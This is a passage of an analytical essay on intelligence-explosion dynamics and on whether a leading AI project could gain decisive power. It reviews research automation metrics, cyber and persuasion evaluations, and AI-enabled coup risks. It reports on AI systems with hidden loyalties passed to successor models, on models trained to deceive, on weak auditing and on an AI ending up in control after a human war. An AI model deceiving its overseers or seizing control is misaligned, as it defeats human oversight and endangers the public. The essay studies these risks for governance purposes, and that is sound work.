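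Ord proves that A can reach a vertical asymptote only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough that infinitely many loops fit into a finite time. Loops of two years, one year, half a year and so on qualify, because they all fit into four years. Loops of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, where the nth loop takes 12/n months, shorten too slowly. A laboratory on that schedule would complete about 12,000 loops in ten years, the last of them in under 45 minutes, but would never reach an asymptote. If the loops do shorten fast enough, adding the same fixed amount to A each time is enough to reach one. An asymptote therefore depends mostly on shortening the loop, and bigger gains per loop can't make up for loops that shorten too slowly.

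In the basic equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord finds a large class of faster-than-exponential growth that has no asymptote, and he thinks a strong feedback loop would normally produce growth of this kind. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, then 30 per cent, and so on. After a year it is about 310 times higher. This pattern can continue forever without an asymptote, although someone who knew only the basic equation would expect one.

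The time between generations varies a lot. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but improving the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades. The fast improvements will probably run out soon unless the slower ones also make progress. If each new model needs a 100-day training run, a project gets fewer than four generations a year.

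Ord therefore suggests that an explosion might have several phases. Growth would speed up while AI removes human delays, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop is as short as possible, and then level off. It could level off well below the limits of intelligence, for example because neural networks have reached their limits or because some skills have no training data.

These results weaken forecasts of a superintelligence that appears overnight. They weaken premise 2 much less, because a project needs only enough improvement to get from its current model to a superintelligence, not infinite growth. In the example with yearly steps, A grew more than three-million-fold in five loops.

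### Whether extra researchers need extra chips

AI researchers need chips both to run and to test their ideas. Experiments already take up most of a laboratory's compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but only enough chips for ten large experiments a month, most of the researchers may have little to do.

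Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether labour can replace this experimental compute. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, their pay, the price of compute and how much compute was used for research.

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages. If it is above 1, labour and compute can largely replace each other, and an explosion is possible as long as λ exceeds β. If it is below 1, compute becomes a bottleneck, and an explosion is possible only if ideas become easier to find as the field advances, so that even a fixed group of human researchers could set one off. They find that fairly implausible.

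Their two models gave opposite results. In the first, research depends on the total amount of research compute, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58. In the second, it depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest model. Such experiments have become more expensive as models have grown, even though each operation has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this model is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense here, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

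The data can't settle which model is right. The paper had no separate figures for research compute, so it assumed that research compute was always one third of training compute. Under that assumption, every laboratory in the data could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year, so the data couldn't show any laboratory trading experiments for staff. The value near zero may therefore come mostly from the assumption. The 2.58 is also shaky, because it depends on research compute having grown at exactly the same rate as training compute. The staff counts include people who don't do research, and some of the pay figures come from job advertisements.

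Small experiments might get around the computing bottleneck. If a laboratory can learn the same thing from a model one thousandth the size, it can run a thousand times as many experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues took a similar approach, fitting their formula mostly to small models. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, then compare the teams' progress. An easier option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

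### More tasks and cheaper work

The basic equation also assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks and separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion happens only if both improve fast enough.

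Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly and nothing can replace the other 10 per cent. Research then goes ten times as fast, because all the human staff can move to the remaining tenth. Making the AI more efficient doesn't speed it up further. Anthropic has met a small version of this problem. Human code review became the constraint as its Claude models wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Greater capability isn't enough by itself either, because if an AI learns to do more tasks but needs as much computing power to run, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more work.

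Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind of progress, and both returns have to be above 1. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research labour at leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4. This gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency, barely above that threshold.

For capability, Tadepalli combines METR's measurements of how long a task AI can do with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. On this estimate, each time that length doubles, AI can do about 60 per cent of the work that previously only humans could do. The estimated return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

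All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. That share depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of the combinations.

One weakness of the capability estimate is that its task lengths come from 96 tasks METR chose for a test, while real research includes problems that take months. If long problems make up more of real research than of the test, each doubling automates less. With the least favourable task distribution in the simulations, each doubling would automate only about 30 per cent of the remaining work. Even then, with everything else unchanged, the capability return would be about 1.4 and the condition would still hold.

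A more serious problem is that the model omits experimental compute. We can use it to estimate whether AI could supply enough research labour, but if the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu looked for is real, that labour may not be sufficient for an explosion. The model also omits the possibility that AI becomes much better than any human at choosing what to research, which could make an explosion easier.

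### Whether the loop can sustain itself now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's feedback is strong enough to keep speeding up progress without more staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

In their calculation, one doubling of algorithmic efficiency should raise the index by about 4.5 points, based on the historical relationship between compute and scores. They assume that λ/β is 1, so the 4.5-point gain must double research effort, or the next doubling of efficiency will take longer. Doubling research effort over those points requires an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

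The best available evidence suggests that productivity rises by about 9 per cent for each point on the index. Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with early 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit from AI, and count a 16-point rise in the index since then. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency multiplies research effort by only about 1.5. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and they note that total research effort depends on compute as well as on how productive people are at their tasks.

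They conclude that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. This conclusion depends on their assumptions. If λ/β were 1.89, as estimated for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent per point, and 9 per cent would be just enough. The 9 per cent is also an average, which could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19 per cent.

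A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up a project. If the 9 per cent figure is right, one doubling of efficiency leads to another 0.56 of a doubling, which leads to another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 doublings. If the project keeps adding staff and chips, as any large project would, feedback of this strength would eventually more than double the rate at which its algorithms improve.

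### What the laboratories report

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The figure was 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Tadepalli, the company divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings.

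If Claude instantly did the 26 per cent of the work that it leads, and the staff moved to the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be smaller because people still supervise Claude's work, or larger if Claude also helps with the other 74 per cent. The index is consistent with the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. That finding is also a reason to doubt the fourfold productivity figure.

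A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the share of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. A laboratory might use AI to run thousands of minor experiments that it would never have paid people to do. AI's share of the work would then rise a lot, but progress might hardly speed up.

OpenAI announced in September 2026, based on its own measurements, that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still working under human supervision, by March 2028.

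*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 workdays of AI labour for every human workday. The figure measures how much work the AI does but not how useful that work is, so it can't be read as three extra researchers for every person.

Tests by outsiders have had mixed results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one on reproducing research results, in which AI succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of four attempts at fully autonomous research, which found weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, much less than the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported.

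Such self-reports can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but nobody has shown that people have become better at judging the effect.

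*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, says existing evidence isn't good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Most of it comes from what companies choose to publish. The report therefore warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Ord makes the useful suggestion that laboratories also be required to report their generation times.

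### Whether the loop would find the missing ideas

A project could have a working loop and still not get the research it needs. AI learns most easily from tasks where a program can check the answer, such as making code run faster or reducing a model's loss. Cunningham and colleagues think progress could speed up on these narrow tasks well before it does on broader ones. Some of the narrow tasks also leave limited room for improvement. If code already runs at half the chip's maximum speed, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast.

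Choosing what to investigate is harder to check, because a good choice may take months to show results. Some evidence suggests that AI is improving at this too. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. The result is impressive, though it comes from the company's own test, and picking the better next step in an existing project is much easier than inventing a new kind of AI.

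Forecasters disagree about how soon this will matter. In August 2025, METR asked a panel how likely it was that effective compute, which combines chips with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. In May 2026, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, put the chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. His forecast is compatible with the panel's, since an AI might build its successor no faster than people would. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI admits it doesn't yet know how to "safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, and "aligned" means that the AI follows human intentions.

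Automated research makes premise 2 more plausible than it would be if people had to find every idea. It helps most if many small improvements to present methods would add up to superintelligence, since AI can already make some of those. If LeCun is right that language models won't get close to superintelligence, the AI would have to discover a different approach. A narrow research system might find one by accident, for instance while looking for a way to learn from less data, but it might instead spend years making language models cheaper.

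## How command of superior AI becomes power

Suppose the research succeeds and one project has an AI well ahead of everyone else's. Premise 3 is that this AI would give its owner great leverage. But an AI only produces text, designs, code and commands to machines, and these have no effect until somebody or something acts on them. The owner's power would therefore depend on having people and machines that carry out the AI's plans, as well as on how capable the AI is.

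Bostrom's *Superintelligence* traces humanity's dominance over other animals to a fairly small improvement in our brains. *Superintelligence 8*, a post from the reading group on the book, quotes an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who points out that much larger increases in brain size came before humans and brought no such power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether the right comparison might be an elephant and a mouse, since the elephant is far cleverer but has almost no control over what mice do.

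Readers who discussed the post suggested that Davis's elephant lacks the knowledge and tools that earlier generations of humans passed on, which give us most of our power. People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but no writing, farms or engines. One reader noted, though, that even Stone Age humans had spread across the planet in a way chimpanzees never did. An AI would inherit most of the knowledge, because it trains on what people have written, but it wouldn't inherit the farms and engines, which already have owners.

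### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He had in mind an AI acting for itself, but the AI's owner could use the same skills by giving it orders.

Nick Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. A hacking superpower would mean outdoing every intelligence service, criminal gang and security company in the world put together. Gaining leverage takes much less skill, since it is often enough to be better than the people trying to stop you.

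An AI's skill at AI research gives its owner no direct power over anyone, but the AI could use it to train itself in skills that do, such as hacking or persuasion.

### How many workers the chips would provide

The other five skills all become more useful with a lot of cheap expert labour. Berg and Ho's imagined project has 27 million H100-equivalents. If each could run one AI worker at the speed of a human expert, the project would have 27 million AI workers. That assumption is roughly right if an AI needs as much computation as Cotra's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

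Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that an AI can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American worker works about 1,800. Each AI worker would therefore do the work of nearly five people. The number of chips per worker is a guess, so the table also shows the results for ten times as many chips and for a tenth as many.

| Chips per AI worker | AI workers | Equivalent in full-time people |
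|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 million | 13 million |
| 1 | 27 million | 130 million |
| 0.1 | 270 million | 1.3 billion |

The equivalent of about 20 million full-time people work in research and development worldwide, according to an estimate that Davidson and colleagues cite. Even if each AI worker needed ten chips, the project would have about two thirds as much labour. It would need many of its chips for training and experiments, however. If it used only a fifth of them to run AI workers, at ten chips each, it would have the labour of 2.6 million people, still many times the research staff of any company.

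The true uncertainty is much wider than the table shows. Published estimates of the brain's computation run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At the top of that range, each worker would need about 125 chips, and the whole stock of chips would do the work of only about a million people. All the figures assume the extra workers have something useful to do, which depends on the task.

### Research and weapons

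Cheap labour is most useful for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives codebreaking as an example. Six mathematicians at $20,000 a month each cost about $1.4 million a year, and might produce one promising new method in that time. The paper estimates that AI agents could invent and test a thousand methods in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, or about 30 cents each. At that price, the AI would be the better buy even if each of its attempts were only a four-millionth as likely to succeed as the team's.

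That calculation overstates the AI's chances if its thousand methods are variations on the same few ideas, because they would then all fail together. It also applies only where methods are easy to test. A computer can test a new way of factoring numbers in moments, but testing a new missile requires flying it.

AI has already sped up some research. Generous and colleagues note that scientists used to find about 2,500 new stable inorganic compounds a year, and that AI has added nearly 400,000, which would have taken 160 years at the old rate. But someone who wants better tank armour still has to make and test the promising compounds, then build a factory.

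Manufacturing can matter more than design. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on making fuel, so an AI that designed the uranium bomb in an afternoon would have saved little money, and the Army would still have had to wait for the uranium.

Modern weapons take even longer to build. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. These delays would hold back the owner of a superior AI, but they would also stop its rivals from quickly fixing any weakness the AI found in their weapons. Superior AI may therefore do more to undermine existing forces than to create new ones. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that, as far as they knew, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They added that a country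 with such a breakthrough would try to keep it secret.

Robots could eventually remove much of the factory bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But robots still can't do most of what a factory worker does, and the first million would have to be built in factories that people run.

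### Money

About half of the world's output, or roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, according to Davidson and colleagues. An owner who earned 1 per cent of that by selling AI labour would receive $500 billion a year, twice what Berg and Ho's project would spend.

The owner's profit would depend on competition as well as on how good the AI was. If two companies sold equally capable AI workers, they would have to undercut each other, and customers would get most of the benefit. A company with the only such AI could charge almost as much as employers had paid for the human labour it replaced.

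Money can buy factories, lawyers, other companies and sometimes politicians, so it supplies much of what the other routes lack. But wealth is useful only while other people respect the owner's claim to it. A government can tax a company, break it up or freeze its accounts. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried that an AI could trade shares well enough to acquire a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets rather than allow that.

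### Breaking into computers

Computer attacks turn intelligence into action most directly, because the target is a machine that carries out instructions. They are also easier to test than most other routes to power. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes its spring 2026 tests of Anthropic's model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some tests were puzzles in which the model had to find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview solved the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, 73 per cent of the time.

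A harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to full takeover. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could produce, so a higher limit would probably have helped.

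A newer version finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. The newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack on industrial equipment, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. This second result is better evidence of progress because no model had finished that attack before.

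These networks were easier to attack than many real ones. They had no defensive software and nobody watching for intruders. The model started with access to the network and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but that the tests can't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has since shown that AI agents can break into a real technology company.

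Even a successful break-in falls far short of giving an attacker political power. The attacker can blackmail people with a ministry's stolen files or cause chaos by shutting down its computers, but can't make its officials follow orders. Defenders can also restore their backups and use similar AI to find and fix the weakness. A break-in would bring power much more directly if the ministry's officials or the army's soldiers were machines.

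### Persuasion

An owner of superior AI may be able to use it to persuade people they can't command. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it by text message for around 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers compared their results with a control group's, whose members chatted with an AI about something non-political.

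| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were serious opponents. Four were world champions, and the debaters chose the topics. The researchers paid them to prepare and offered a top prize of £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

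The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded participants about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

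In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm with years of experience raising money for the charity gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

Most of the effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. In the first three experiments, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

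A shift of 12.9 points on an agreement scale is also very different from a 12.9-point swing in an election. The participants were paid for a long conversation with one side. Voters can ignore a message, and they also hear from the other side, which may be using an equally persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in mass persuasion, a message's reach can matter more than how convincing it is.

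Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a company with a popular one already has an audience it could try to persuade. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect on people's political views last or grow. The company could also influence a campaign by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every party had equal access to the models. That would give it leverage over politicians who need its help, though they could still regulate it or use another company's models.

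### Planning

Good planning makes the other routes more useful, because someone has to decide which company to buy, which official to approach and what to do when things go wrong. An AI that thought ten times as fast as a person and never slept could do a month's thinking in a day. Its owner could revise a plan many times before opponents had met to discuss a response. Davidson and colleagues suggest that such an AI could find valuable alliances and exploit gaps in the law, but say it isn't clear how much better than people it would be.

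Politics is hard to master through practice. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to see which strategy wins, rivals hide their intentions, and a small accident can change the outcome. An AI could rehearse in simulations, but the simulated voters and generals might not behave like real ones. Political plans also need people to carry them out, so even a flawless plan to overthrow a government fails if the soldiers it depends on refuse to take part.

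### People who can refuse

Rulers have always depended on other people's cooperation, and Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could end this dependence. Even a dictator can't police a city, collect taxes or run power stations alone. He needs soldiers, officials and workers, and must keep enough of them loyal, paid or frightened. Any of them can refuse an order, leak it to a journalist or go on strike.

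In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead. The next official in line obeyed, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency.

Refusal protects people partly because large undertakings need many helpers. Suppose carrying out an illegal order takes 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With only ten people, the chance is about 90 per cent.

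If AI could do the work a ruler now depends on other people to do, he would no longer need their consent. Strikes would be much less effective, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered, which is already a problem in some countries that depend on oil revenue. Cheap AI officials would also let the government enforce laws it now lacks the staff to enforce, perhaps only against its opponents. Once secure, the ruler could replace even the allies who had helped him take power.

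Copies of one AI model don't make independent decisions, so they will probably either all carry out an illegal order or all refuse it. Replacing people with AI could therefore make a coup harder if developers trained the model to refuse such orders and nobody could secretly retrain it. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to adopt rules requiring both safeguards before AI is capable enough to help with a coup.

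### Three dangers and whom they favour

The first danger Davidson and colleagues describe is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. This favours people who already hold office, especially heads of state and senior military officers. They may want obedient AI for ordinary reasons, such as carrying out their policies, long before they think of seizing power. A president who commands the armed forces also has a legitimate claim to their obedience. In a crisis, an army might deploy AI soldiers before anyone had decided what they should do when the president's orders conflict with the law. Even with more time, a rule for such conflicts would be hard to write, because laws are often ambiguous and an AI may have too little information to tell whether an order is legal.

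An AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve one party while working for another. Executives at AI companies are best placed to arrange this because they control how the models are made, though an official, an employee or a foreign state might also try it. The risk would grow as AI took over AI research, because fewer people would be watching and each model could pass the loyalty on to its successor. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025, secretly giving a leading model such a loyalty would have been very difficult. Researchers had trained models to deceive people, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Detection methods should improve, but outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were checking.

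The remaining danger is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable AI. This favours the executives or officials in charge of a leading project, who could use the AI's skills in hacking, strategy or weapons research even if no army had adopted AI. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a mild example. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release and let selected organisations use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software. This was probably sensible, but it meant a private company decided who could use the model to defend themselves.

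These dangers make each other worse. An executive whose AI workers obey only him has fewer human colleagues who might notice a hidden loyalty. If he also has exclusive access to the best AI, he may be able to hide that loyalty too well for anyone else to detect.

A single national project would make all this harder to prevent. No outside laboratory would know enough to check its models properly, no rival's AI would be good enough to monitor them, and the government and army would depend on one supplier. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project might be better protected against theft and under less pressure to rush, two of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting one. They would still avoid centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and they want legislators and courts to oversee any project that goes ahead.

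Their argument is about what AI would make possible, and they make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups have been rare in stable democracies. All three dangers require AI far more capable than the models of 2025, and the loyalty problems also require governments and armies to hand over a great deal of work to AI. No country has replaced its army with AI models, though the models have improved quickly since 2025.

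### Slow institutions

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will transform society so quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a technology, building useful products with it and getting people to change how they work. The last step can take decades, however good the invention is. Factories gained little from electricity until owners reorganised their buildings and jobs around electric motors, instead of just swapping out the steam engine. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill people have good reasons to be even slower.

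Narayanan and Kapoor also think people with good tools are much harder to beat than people without them. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The donation experiment counts somewhat against the second prediction, since the AI was three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give money. But giving a few pence to a respected charity is a small sacrifice, and the canvassers couldn't paste in prepared answers or use AI themselves.

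One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an owner can gain leverage from AI before most others adopt it. An AI company can automate its own research while hospitals are still deciding whether to use the technology, and a hacker can use it against victims who haven't adopted it. Slow institutions may even be easier targets, because a ministry that takes ten years to replace its software may remain vulnerable for that long. Davidson and colleagues add that armies will be under strong pressure to automate, since falling behind a rival is dangerous. If so, the leverage AI gives its owner depends less on the average speed of adoption than on how quickly the most eager users adopt it.

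This reply is convincing for hacking and AI research, where a small group can act alone, but less so for routes that require new factories or the obedience of a whole population. Replacing soldiers and officials would take robots, money and new laws, and many of the people it threatened could obstruct it. A ruler might not have to replace them all, because past coups have succeeded with a small part of the army while the rest stood aside. Even so, a gradual change would give parliaments and courts time to decide whose orders the machines should follow.

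## Whether one project could overpower its rivals

Parliaments and courts may slow a power grab in their own country, but they can't restrain a foreign state that has its own army and chips. In the most ambitious version of premise 3, the leading project could overpower foreign rivals too, even if they all worked together.

### What counts as decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage, in a passage quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination. A company with this advantage could defeat its own government, that government's allies and everyone else. A company could lead its rivals without coming close to this. If its model were three months ahead of anyone else's, it still couldn't force anyone to do anything, and even with a monopoly on AI office workers it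 would be subject to its government.

The closest historical case may be the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. One reader argued in the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe.

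Some American officers wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union, according to the blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. President Eisenhower rejected the idea in the 1950s, when the Soviets had bombs but few ways to deliver them. He said, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

The blog post argues that an advantage nobody would ever use shouldn't count as decisive, so its definition requires that the holder plausibly be willing to use it. Under this definition, a germ that killed 99 per cent of humanity might give a decisive advantage to terrorists who were immune to it, but not to a democracy. Bostrom separates the ability to dominate from the willingness to do so, which suits premise 3 better because that premise is about what AI would let its owner do.

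In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would let its holder win with negligible harm to itself. A state that is certain to win a war but would lose three cities has only a decisive advantage, and might well leave its rivals alone.

Bostrom also uses the word "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the top, which nobody can challenge. A decisive strategic advantage is an ability rather than a kind of world, so either can exist without the other. A project could have the ability and choose not to use it. Countries could also create a singleton peacefully by agreeing to form a world government.

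### From months to multiples

A leading project is 2ⁿ times as capable as its rival, where n is its lead in months divided by the number of months capability takes to double. If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lead makes a project twice as capable as its rival, and a one-year lead makes it eight times as capable.

The gap could grow much faster if the leader automated its research first. Suppose the leader's research runs ten times as fast while the rival's stays at the old pace. Over the next four months, the leader makes 40 months' worth of progress, or ten doublings, while the rival doubles once. The leader started at twice the rival's level, so it ends up 2 × 1,024 / 2 = 1,024 times as capable as the rival.

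The rival then reaches the point at which the leader's research sped up. If its research speeds up in the same way, both projects double their capability every 12 days and the ratio between them stops growing. The rival is still four months behind, but that lag now makes the leader about a thousand times as capable, rather than twice as capable.

| Lead | Gap if capability doubles every 4 months | Gap if it doubles every 12 days |
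|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 5.7 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 1,024 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | about 1 billion times |

A billionfold gap in capability is hard to believe, because it would take thirty doublings in one year and some limit would probably stop the leader first. Once the leader stops improving, a rival four months behind catches up four months later. A huge gap could therefore be short-lived, so the leader would have to use it quickly.

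Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the AI race has a finishing line. They imagine AI passing through a series of capability levels, where level 30 might be enough to dominate level 15 but not level 29. People who want to race seem to assume instead that the first project to reach some particular level will dominate every project below it, even one just a level behind. Delaney agrees that dominance depends on the size of the gap, so reaching superintelligence a week before China wouldn't automatically make the United States supreme.

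If each level is one doubling, a 15-level gap requires a five-year lead at the ordinary pace but only a six-month lead at the faster one. The objection is therefore stronger against the idea that a lead of a few weeks could be decisive than against a project that automates its research six months before anyone else and keeps its methods secret.

### A thousand times as capable at what?

A thousandfold gap in capability wouldn't make the leader a thousand times as powerful. If the gap comes from ten doublings in efficiency, the leader can run a thousand times as many copies of its AI on the same chips, but it still has the same number of factories, missiles and friendly governments.

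Readers of *Superintelligence 7* discussed an estimate that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented that even that gain would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. A thousandfold gain would make the team's budget equivalent to $1 trillion, while the world spends more than $2 trillion a year on its armed forces.

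The national project that Berg and Ho imagine spends $244 billion a year, so it would need to become only about 40 times as productive to match the $10 trillion in the estimate. This assumes that everything the project buys becomes more productive, which is generous, since most of the money goes on chips.

Another reader objected that the team wouldn't have to outproduce the whole economy, because it could defeat the armies or steal what others made. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, which also takes a lot of people and equipment. He thought others were more likely to seize a rich firm's property by force than the firm was to rob the world and get away with it.

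The Spanish conquests show that a small force can sometimes defeat a huge one. Cortés and Pizarro each arrived with a few hundred men and brought down an empire of millions. They had better weapons, but they also took rulers hostage, benefited from epidemics and recruited large numbers of local people who hated the existing empire. When readers raised these points with Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, he replied that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans and ending up in control when the war was over. This is plausible, but it makes the outcome depend on politics as well as on the technological gap, because a leading project would need much less of an advantage if its rivals hated one another too much to unite.

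### Whether gradual progress would be enough

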